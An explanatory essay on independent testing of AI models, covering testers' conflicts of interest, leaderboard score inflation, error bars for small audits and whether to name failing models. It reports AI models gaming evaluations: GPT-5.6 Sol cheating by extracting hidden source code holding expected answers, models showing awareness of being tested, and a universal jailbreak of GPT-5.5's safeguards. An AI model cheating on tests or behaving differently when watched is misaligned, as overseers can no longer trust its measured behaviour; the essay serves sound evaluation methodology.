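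Irregular may have had good reasons for some of this. Its contracts may have prevented it from naming clients, and a developer needs time to find out what its model did and warn the organisations affected. But Irregular also had commercial reasons to say little, because it was protecting its clients' reputations and its own. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue to work with it.

A contract could let the tester publish the number of clients affected without naming them. Under such a contract, Irregular could have said in early August that there were four. Reporters might have guessed the fourth, since few companies build such models, but organisations trying to work out whether they had been attacked would have known to keep looking.

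### The Gujarat experiment

The best experiment on auditors' pay comes from a different industry. In the western Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they hire and pay the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for some factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

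The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Paying the auditor | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool pays, 45,000 rupees on average |
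| Checking the work | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Rewarding accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings match the repeats |

The usual audit fee was suspiciously low. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but people in the industry said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

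The repeat readings confirmed this. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant. When independent engineers measured the same plants, 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

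The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where the plant was not paying them, so better auditors replacing worse ones can't explain the change. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

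The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the plants under the usual system, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into the water. This result is less certain than the one on reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. If the most extreme readings are capped, the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

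### How far the experiment applies to AI

The study is strong evidence that the same people report differently when someone else chooses them, pays them and checks their work. It can't show which of these changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which hints that rewarding accuracy helped. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonuses, so something else could have caused the jump.

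Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The plants wanted to pass, as does a developer that needs a certificate to show a regulator, so the comparison works well for certification. It works less well for red-teaming, where the developer pays someone to find flaws and has a reason to want an accurate private report even if it hides those flaws from the public.

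AI tests are also harder to re-check than the chimney measurements in Gujarat, which a second team could repeat with the same equipment, typically about ten days later. A developer may have replaced its model by then, and two testers can disagree about whether an answer counts as a failure. Re-checking an AI test is still possible, but it requires a fixed version of the model and a clear definition of failure.

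The study's result on pollution applies least to AI testing. Gujarat's regulator could close plants or cut off their electricity and water, and about 10% of the plants had lost a utility connection in the year before the study, so plants had good reason to fear an honest report. Most AI testers have no such authority behind them, so more accurate reports might not change developers' behaviour as much.

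### Firms that sell the remedy

Some testers, such as NewsGuard, want the public to hear about failures because they sell a remedy. In October 2024, O'Connor (2024) reported in *How Journalistic Red-Teaming Can Help AI Companies Fix Misinformation Blindspots* that leading AI models failed 30% to 50% of the time when NewsGuard prompted them about known false stories. She ended by inviting developers to become clients. NewsGuard's *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* describes its regular public tests, then offers AI companies custom red-teaming and a licence to use NewsGuard's database of false claims.

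This arrangement rewards NewsGuard for publishing high failure rates, which make its service look necessary. It also gives the firm a reason not to single out companies that might buy the service. O'Connor listed the ten chatbots that NewsGuard tested but called those in the examples "Chatbot 1" and "Chatbot 5".

That pattern is consistent with protecting potential customers, but it doesn't prove that motive. O'Connor argued that misinformation was an industry-wide problem, which is a reasonable ground for reporting an average. NewsGuard also began publishing named scores in 2025, so selling to developers does not always stop a firm from naming them.

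NewsGuard draws the ten false claims for each monthly test from the same database that it offers to developers under licence. A developer with a licence could train its model to recognise those claims and score better than a rival that had not paid. Its users would benefit because the model would repeat fewer falsehoods, but the comparison with the rival would be unfair. NewsGuard could largely solve this by testing models on claims it has not yet supplied to licensees and by stating which tested companies hold a licence.

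NewsGuard also writes that its red-teaming reduces failures "by two thirds or more". Neither the monitor's page nor O'Connor's article gives the models, the number of trials or the prompts behind this figure, so readers should treat it as a sales claim. If NewsGuard measured the improvement on the same false stories it had given the developer to fix, the figure would be weak evidence of how the model handles new ones.

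Security companies that sell filters for chatbots are in a similar position. Suppose a firm reports that it broke Corvane's assistant with all 50 of its prompts and that its own filter would have blocked them. The result may be true, but the firm chose the prompts and the definition of a failure, and it would probably not have advertised a test in which the assistant did well. A reader should look for the full set of prompts and for results on competing filters, and ask how many products the firm tested before it picked one to write about.

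### A public ranking with private customers

Arena, formerly called LMArena, runs a popular ranking of AI models that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

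Arena now earns money from some of the companies it ranks. In September 2025, it began selling detailed analyses of its users' votes to developers and other businesses. By June 2026, these sales had reached an annual rate of 100 million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Roof and Drew reported in The Information that the customers included OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. Developers also like to cite Arena rankings when they announce a model. Arena could lose sales if a ranking annoyed a developer, but its rankings would be worth much less to everyone if the public stopped trusting them.

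A dispute over the ranking began in April 2025, before the paid service existed, when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused the ranking of favouring large developers. The paper found that a few companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model under false names, then letting the public see only the score of the version they released. Meta had 27 such versions in the ranking shortly before it launched Llama 4. The paper found no academic laboratory doing the same.

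Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, even if all the versions are equally good. Every score contains some random error, and the version with the highest score will usually be one that got lucky. If *N* identical versions have a true score of *s*, and the random error has a standard deviation of *σ*, then the highest of the *N* scores will on average be

*s* + *c*(*N*) × *σ*

where *c*(*N*) grows slowly with the number of versions. For normally distributed errors, it is about 0.6 for two versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50.

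Singh and colleagues tried this on the real ranking. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from such random differences.

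LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had also run a simulation, but they give incompatible results for it. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena objected that the larger figure came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the scores vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, likewise puts the effect at about a tenth of the claimed size.

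The formula helps reconcile some of these numbers. The two identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If those were 95% intervals, *σ* was about 11, and the best of 27 identical versions would gain about 22 points by chance. LMArena's estimate of 11 points for 50 versions implies a *σ* of about 5, which is plausible once more votes have come in. The gain also shrinks after release. If the winning version receives 3,000 votes on top of the 3,000 the developer used to pick it, about half the gain should remain.

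The inflation is therefore real, but once a model has been public for a while, it is probably closer to LMArena's figure than to 100 points. It matters most on launch day, when developers announce their rank.

LMArena also argued that developers were free to choose their best version, that this helped users, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and open to everyone. Choosing a better model does help users, but Singh and colleagues point out that only some developers seemed to know they could test in bulk. They aren't neutral either, since many of them work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, as they disclose in the paper. LMArena added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

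Arena has since improved its policy. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score that includes votes from before release is marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that launches a model early on Arena and wants its score on the leaderboard at that launch must confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop, so a developer can't withdraw a released model for doing badly.

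Developers may still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any they dislike. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to a few versions at a time, perhaps three. Arena could fairly argue that scores for models that are never released are of little use to readers, but the number of versions tested would be useful. Arena could print that number next to the released version's score without revealing anything else about the others.

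### Donors and governments

A tester can avoid taking fees from developers. METR accepts no compensation for evaluating AI models or reviewing companies' risk assessments. It does accept free access to models and free usage from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

METR still depends on developers for access, which can influence a tester much as money does. It lists 15 reports on models up to September 2026 and worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three were about Chinese models.

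Testers that decline fees need donors or public money, which create their own incentives. A donor who worries about catastrophic risks may find an alarming result more interesting than a reassuring one, which gives the tester a reason to publish alarming results promptly and leave reassuring ones unpublished. Koivula and Tlaie also call philanthropic support unpredictable. A small group that depends on a single foundation could find it as hard to contradict its donor as a commercial firm does to contradict a client.

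Governments can pay for long-term work and need not sell anything to developers. But ministers may want to withhold findings to attract AI companies or avoid a public argument with them. American officials reportedly withheld the red-teaming report after the 2024 exercise. Requiring a public testing body to publish by a set date, unless it gives a specific security reason, would reduce this risk.

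### Pooling the money or declining it

Koivula and Tlaie propose that large AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the testers. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at about 10 to 50 million dollars for a leading company. Testers would have to move on from a company after a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference.

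This proposal addresses the main problem, that a developer can choose a lenient tester and drop a strict one. The Gujarat experiment offers some support for the proposal but doesn't fully test it. The researchers raised the money themselves, so the plants had no contributions to withdraw, and they assigned auditors at random. Under a voluntary fund, developers could threaten to stop paying if they disliked the results. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum help start the fund, but the forum's members are the companies the testers would assess.

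Binding commitments lasting several years would reduce the threat. Assigning work at random among qualified testers would also help, because a fund that picks whom to hire could itself become the customer testers are afraid to offend.

Declining payment is simpler and usually good enough for tests of public products, because the costs are modest. It works less well for long tests of unreleased models, which need expensive specialists. If only unpaid testers could do these longer tests, there would probably be far fewer of them.

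### Flat fees and disclosure

A tester who takes a developer's money can at least insist on a fixed fee, paid before the results are known, so that the developer can't withhold it because of a bad result. Duflo and colleagues note that a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies required companies to pay for ratings upfront.

The developer can still take its next contract elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake, which suggests that hopes of future work matter as well as the current fee.

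The size of the fee also matters. In Gujarat, an audit fee lower than the cost of taking the measurements was itself a warning sign. If Corvane pays the pharmacists for two days' work and receives a report on 600 carefully marked responses, someone should ask how they did that much work for the fee.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships by those who audit leading AI companies. Any tester can already disclose these voluntarily, with little effort. A useful statement would cover fees, free access and shareholdings. It would also cover sales to the developer's competitors, because a tester that works for one company may gain by criticising another. In their report, the pharmacists might state that Corvane paid them 20,000 dollars before testing began, that none owns shares in an AI company, and that one advises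 a competitor of Corvane.

Before signing a contract, testers need to secure the right to disclose their fee, because a confidentiality clause like OpenAI's would otherwise cover it. Readers who know about a payment know that bias is possible but not how large it is, and a tester who has declared a conflict may feel freer to let it affect their work. Disclosure is still worthwhile, because readers can't look for the effects of a payment they don't know about.

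### Independence rules in law

Financial auditing is an example of how the law can protect independence. After Enron, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audit. It also put auditors under a non-profit supervisor that decides who may do the work, investigates complaints and sets fines. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this.

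After these reforms, companies still chose and paid their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

Brundage and colleagues would borrow several of these ideas for AI. They propose a supervisor for auditors, modelled on the American one, standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could do the auditing and so could gain from a requirement to hire auditors.

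A ban on selling other services would affect AI testers more than large accounting firms, since testing companies are small and often depend on those services for income. Waiting periods would also shrink the pool of testers, because many people qualified to test a leading model have worked for a company that builds one. A law could start with the clearest conflict of interest by forbidding a firm to certify a safeguard it designed or sold. Such rules would normally apply only to official audits, so a newspaper or charity could still test a public chatbot as it likes, and readers would still have to judge its funding for themselves.

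Random re-checks, like those in the Gujarat package, don't require a new law or a common fund. Before the pharmacists begin, a medical journal could appoint a second team to re-mark 120 of their 600 saved responses, chosen at random once they finish, and publish how often the two teams disagree. This would catch a vendor that had counted harmless answers as failures just as well as a paid tester who had been too lenient.

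## Confirming the failure before naming a model

Re-marking saved responses can't make up for too few prompts or a missing record of which model version was tested. Testers need to deal with those problems before they name a model.

### Recording the failure and defining it

A tester who sees a bad answer should immediately save the whole conversation, along with the date, product, version and settings. The tester should also record the subscription tier, location, language and any earlier conversations, which NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists among the things that can change a chatbot's answers.

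If several companies host the same model, the tester should also record which host they used. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a model's capabilities may differ materially between hosts. For example, one host might limit how much text the model can take in. If early results differ greatly from published scores, the tester may have a degraded copy and should investigate before going further.

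The tester should then write down what will count as a failure before the main test begins. Otherwise the tester can easily stretch the definition to fit whatever the model produces. In its test of chatbots on foreign propaganda, NPR asked whether each response began with an accurate answer or a challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A response that met all three criteria was a "debunk", and one that met none was a complete failure. NPR called any mixture "muddled" and counted it as a failure too.

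Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. This objection is strongest for the muddled answers. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. It added only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Many readers would stop before then, so NPR had good reason not to call this a debunk. A tester can still report separate figures for muddled answers and complete failures, so readers who agree with Google can discount the muddled ones.

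How testers define failure can reverse a finding. NewsGuard reported that the average failure rate rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025, counting only repeated falsehoods as failures. If refusals to answer also count, the rate fell from 49% to 35%.

The International Network considers preregistration best practice, meaning that testers document and approve their plans before they start work on the model. A small group could send a colleague a dated file with its prompts, definition of failure and planned number of trials. If the model fails unexpectedly, the group can still report the failure, but should say that its plan did not cover this kind of failure.

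Testers also need to separate the prompts they experiment with from the prompts they count. The network calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. It suggests exploring with two to five items, refining the method on 70% to 80% of the items, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result. The same applies to measuring failures. If the pharmacists reworded their warfarin question until Corvane's assistant gave a dangerous answer, the failure rate on that wording would be a poor guide to the rate on other patients' questions. They would need fresh wordings to estimate the general rate.

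### Repeating the prompt

Repeated trials show whether a bad answer was a fluke, but they are a poor substitute for new questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error. If a tester asks *n* independent questions *K* times each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

(*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

where *B* is the variation in difficulty between questions and *W* is the average variation between answers to the same question. More repeats reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success on each question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

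The pharmacists' result is an extreme case, since most of their failures came from two of the twelve wordings. If they want their 14% to describe all the ways a patient might ask, their sample is twelve wordings, not 600 questions. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for related questions like these. If the failures on the two bad wordings are split evenly between them, and the remaining failures are spread evenly across the other ten, clustering raises the standard error from 1.4 percentage points to about 6. This widens the 95% interval from 11% to 17% to roughly 2% to 26%. The failure on the two bad wordings is still beyond doubt, so the pharmacists could safely report that and leave out the general rate.

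Some testers try to avoid variation in a model's answers by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature, because changing the temperature changes the model's behaviour. According to the International Network, answers vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how hosts process requests in batches.

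Testers can check their method by running the same model twice and comparing the results as if they came from two different models. If the method finds a difference between the two runs, it will also find false differences between competing models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that a model can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models.

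### Checking the marking

Testers with thousands of responses often use another language model to mark them. The International Network recommends comparing these marks with human judgements on a representative sample, and recording the output of both the marking model and the tested model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It also recommends that reports state how far human markers agreed with each other.

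Marking errors matter most when failures are rare. If a model truly fails 2% of the time, and the automated marker catches 95% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of good answers, the reported rate will be

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068

or 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. Most of the flagged answers would be harmless. The tester can avoid this by having people read every flagged answer, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many failures the marker missed. These readers shouldn't know which company's model gave the answer.

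NewsGuard's analysts and NPR's journalists marked responses themselves, which avoids this particular problem, though a second marker is still useful for borderline answers.

### Testing rivals and asking someone else to repeat the test

Before naming one model, the tester should run the same prompts on its main competitors in the same week. If all the models fail equally often, a headline about one company would be accurate but misleading.

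The International Network says testers should mark every model's answers by the same criteria, but that whether they use identical prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. A prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model can do. The fairest way to test consumer chatbots is usually with each product's default settings, because most customers use them.

The harness can greatly affect the results of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which performance on cyber tasks improved by up to 59% when the budget was raised from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the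 harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available. A tester who used this feature with one model but not another would partly be comparing harnesses.

Someone else should then reproduce the finding, preferably using only the written instructions. NewsGuard warns that repeating its audits weeks or months later will probably give different results, because companies update their models and more reliable reporting on the false claims appears. It has given researchers newer false claims and prompts on request. Researchers can use these to test whether chatbots still have the same weakness, but not to confirm the original scores.

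The second tester should therefore work at about the same time as the first, and before either contacts the developer. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, so anyone who tried later couldn't have reproduced the failures. Saved responses can prove that a failure happened, but testers need to repeat it promptly to show that it wasn't limited to one account or one afternoon.

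Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and NewsGuard had audited some of the same models as NPR with similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates. Their findings give some support to the general level of failure NPR found, but they aren't a full reproduction, and NewsGuard had also supplied the false claims and fact checks for NPR's test.

### What 30 prompts can show

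NewsGuard's August 2025 audit is a good example of how weakly a small test supports a ranking. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts write three prompts for each of ten false claims: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Each chatbot therefore receives only 30 prompts.

The Decoder published exact rates for eight of the ten chatbots. All of them are multiples of one-thirtieth, so it is easy to recover the number of failures. The intervals in the table use the Wilson method, which works better for small samples than the usual formula. For a failure rate *p* in *n* trials, the 95% Wilson interval is

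[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Chatbot | Failures in 30 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection's Pi | 17 | 57% | 39% to 73% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 47% | 30% to 64% |
| ChatGPT | 12 | 40% | 25% to 58% |
| Meta AI | 12 | 40% | 25% to 58% |
| Copilot | 11 | 37% | 22% to 54% |
| Mistral's Le Chat | 11 | 37% | 22% to 54% |
| Gemini | 5 | 17% | 7% to 34% |
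| Claude | 3 | 10% | 3% to 26% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests of this size. In their simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The usual formula also gives a margin of error of zero when a model never fails. By the Wilson method, a chatbot with no failures in 30 tries could still have a true failure rate as high as 11%.

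Some of the differences between chatbots in the table are statistically significant. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if two chatbots had the same true rate. At the usual 5% threshold, Claude did significantly better than every chatbot except Gemini, and Gemini did significantly better than Perplexity and Pi. The differences in the other 20 of the 28 pairs aren't significant, including the one between Claude and Gemini and all those among the six worst chatbots.

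Even this is generous, because 28 comparisons will probably produce a few gaps by chance. If the threshold is divided by 28 to correct for this, only the gap between Claude and Pi still meets it.

Perplexity failed on two more prompts than ChatGPT. Miller recommends a paired comparison whenever models answer the same questions. This method looks at whether two chatbots failed on the same prompts, and it often detects smaller differences than a comparison of totals. Even in the most favourable case, where Perplexity failed on all twelve prompts that ChatGPT failed on plus two more, it could not establish a difference here, because chance would put both extra failures on the same chatbot half the time.

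### Ten claims are not 30 independent questions

These calculations treat the 30 prompts as independent, but each set of three concerns the same false claim. A chatbot that finds a convincing propaganda site about a claim may well fail all three prompts, while one that finds a good fact check may pass all three. The 30 prompts therefore give NewsGuard less information than 30 separate claims would.

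The standard adjustment divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of prompts per claim and *r* is the correlation between answers about the same claim. If the answers always agreed, *r* would be 1, and 30 prompts would count as only ten independent ones. ChatGPT's interval would then run from about 17% to 69%. The correlation can't have been 1 for every chatbot, because 14 and 17 aren't multiples of three. If it was 0.5, the 30 prompts would count as about 15, and ChatGPT's interval would run from 20% to 64%. On totals alone, Claude's lead over ChatGPT would no longer pass the ordinary 5% test.

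NewsGuard could calculate the correlation from its own data. If it published the result for every prompt, outsiders could also make paired comparisons, which might recover some of the lost precision because every chatbot faced the same ten claims. NPR's test also had 30 questions, but they covered 15 claims. At a correlation of 0.5, NPR's questions would give as much precision as 20 independent ones, compared with 15 for NewsGuard's, with the same number of responses to mark.

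Separating 40% from 47% would take a much larger test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 870 independent prompts for each chatbot. If the tester writes three prompts per claim and results on the same claim have a correlation of 0.5, each chatbot needs twice as many, about 1,740 prompts on 580 claims.

NewsGuard said that after a year of monthly audits, its data on each company was robust enough to draw conclusions. Pooling twelve audits would give 360 responses per chatbot and narrow the interval around a 40% score to about 35–45%, before any allowance for related prompts. But the scores it published covered only August, and a pooled score would average over models that changed during the year.

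The audit is more persuasive as evidence against individual chatbots than as a ranking. Even the lower end of ChatGPT's interval is about 20% to 25%, so NewsGuard could fairly report that ChatGPT often repeated false claims when given prompts like these.

That differs from the rate an ordinary user would experience, because a third of the prompts deliberately seek misinformation. NewsGuard defends these prompts by saying that propagandists use chatbots this way. Separate rates for each type of prompt would help, but each would rest on only ten responses, so NewsGuard would need to test more claims to make them reliable.

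### Cheating and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

More data wouldn't settle a disagreement about how to score it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for a task that the model is expected to complete half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR treated tasks on which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

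| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method has a drawback. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

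METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. That was the right decision, because a reader who saw only 11.3 hours or only 270 would have thought the measurement more precise than it was. OpenAI's playbook describes a similar problem with GPT-5.4, for which METR's estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating.

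A tester might want to report the cheating as a failure in its own right. But METR compared the model with other public models in only one harness, and it notes that the harness's prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat. A headline calling the model the worst cheat would overstate the evidence unless it included those qualifications.

### IBM's high-confidence answers

A developer and an outside tester can publish very different error rates for similar tests, as they did in a dispute over IBM's face-analysis software. After the Gender Shades paper came out, IBM reported that its software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women 3.46% of the time. Auditors who tested IBM's product in August 2018 measured an error rate of 16.97%, almost five times as high.

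The software gives a confidence score with each answer. IBM counted only answers with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors accepted whichever gender had the higher score. For example, if the software made 170 errors on 1,000 photographs, the auditors' method would give an error rate of 17%. If 700 of those answers passed IBM's threshold and 24 of them were wrong, IBM's method would give 3.4%, because it would leave out the other 300 answers and their 146 errors.

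The threshold may not explain the whole difference. IBM tested its software on its own replica of the auditors' benchmark, because the auditors hadn't shared their photographs with any company. The auditors also excluded photographs in which the software found no face.

Both ways of counting are legitimate. IBM's figure is relevant to a customer who discards every answer below 99% confidence, and the auditors' figure is relevant to one who uses every answer. But IBM's figure is of little use without the share of photographs it excluded. Similarly, a tester who leaves a chatbot's refusals out of the total should state how many there were.

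### What the published guidance asks testers to report

OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026, two months before the International Network's guidance. The two documents overlap a good deal.

| | OpenAI | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the test compares systems, estimates a capability or tests safeguards | The objective and a precise definition of what the test measures |
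| Tested system | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Model version, host, code version, settings and safeguards |
| Effort | Tokens, attempts, time and cost | Trials per item and reasoning effort |
| Threats to validity | Cheating, refusals, broken tasks, leaked answers, deliberate underperformance and signs that the model recognises a test | Cheating, refusals, faulty hosting, leaked answers and signs that the model recognises a test |
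| Uncertainty | Not in its list of details to report | Standard errors or intervals |
| Outside its scope | Tests of misalignment or of how a model tends to behave | Red-teaming, agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and interpretation of results |

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. In an evaluation cited by OpenAI, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness that it was being tested. For someone reporting a failure, such awareness usually means the failure rate in ordinary use could be higher than the measured rate.

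OpenAI's list doesn't include a margin of error, so a tester could supply every detail on it and still publish a ranking like NewsGuard's without one. McCaslin and colleagues do ask for measures of uncertainty and the number of runs. They also want the report to state what result would have disproved its conclusion, and whether the testers decided this in advance.

The exclusions matter even more for named failures. Most reports of these failures concern how a model tends to behave, such as how often it repeats a false claim, gives unsafe advice or takes an unauthorised action, and both documents leave out tests of this kind. Much of their advice still applies, such as recording the version, repeating trials and checking the marking. The advice to draw out a model's best performance applies less well, because a tester who wants to know how a product behaves for customers should use it as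 they do.

### OpenAI's interest in its own standard

OpenAI stands to gain from some of its recommendations. It asks people testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own tool for coding agents. This is reasonable for OpenAI's models, since customers are likely to use them there. But OpenAI also suggests Codex's open-source version as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' models. Anyone can inspect the code, but OpenAI has a strong incentive to make its own models work well in Codex, and a rival's model might do better in a different harness.

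The playbook also gives OpenAI grounds to object to a wide range of unwelcome results. When a model performs poorly, OpenAI can argue that the harness was too weak, and when a tester breaks through a safeguard, it can argue that the tester spent more effort than a real attacker would. Either objection may be correct. A tester can prepare for both by reporting results at several budgets and explaining which are realistic for a typical user or attacker.

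Outside testers can't supply everything on OpenAI's list. A charity testing a public chatbot may be unable to find out its reasoning setting or which filters are active. The charity should record these as unknown. A developer that wants to dispute the result on those grounds can publish the missing details.

But several of OpenAI's recommendations could produce results that embarrass it. It wants testers to attack safeguards with the strongest credible method, and cites a British test that found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got round GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. The International Network, whose members are governments, asks for much of the same information. So do McCaslin and colleagues, who work mostly for research organisations but consulted people at AI companies. This agreement is a good reason to accept the reporting requirements,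 whatever OpenAI's motives.

The choice of Codex for comparisons between companies has no such independent support. A tester could run each model in Codex, in its own developer's harness and in one that no competitor built, then call a model worse than its rivals only if it does worse in all three. This would roughly triple the cost. A tester who can afford only one harness should choose the neutral one and say that a different harness might have changed the result.

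## Choosing whether to name the model, when, and in how much detail

A tester who has confirmed a failure must decide whether to name the model, when to publish, and how much to reveal. These decisions are separate, though people often treat them as one choice between secrecy and openness. A tester can name the developer today and never release the prompts, or publish every prompt without saying which model failed. The main reasons to withhold a name are to be fair to the company and to keep the tester's access to it. Prompts are withheld mainly because attackers could use them.

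### What people can do with a name

Users need a name to act on a warning. In NPR's test, Google's AI Overview debunked false stories most of the time, while Microsoft's Bing summaries usually failed to. Someone who knew only the average for AI summaries wouldn't know to be more careful with Bing.

Other researchers need the name too, because they can't repeat a test on an unidentified model. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) first published test results, it called the five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and reported that all of them were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks (AISI, 2024). Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders knew neither the models' names nor whether the institute had tested the latest versions. Without names, any developer could let its customers assume that its model wasn't among the five.

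Naming models may also make developers compete, since companies can advertise good scores and have to explain bad ones to customers. Only retesting can show whether this competition leads to real repairs.

### How naming can mislead

A published test can make the tested companies look worse than companies nobody tested. NPR tested the six most commonly used chatbots in the United States, so a less popular one could have failed more often without any bad publicity. NPR also left out the AI summaries of the Russian search engine Yandex, because Yandex rarely produced any. A reader who skips the methodology might assume that NPR tested Yandex's summaries and found no failures.

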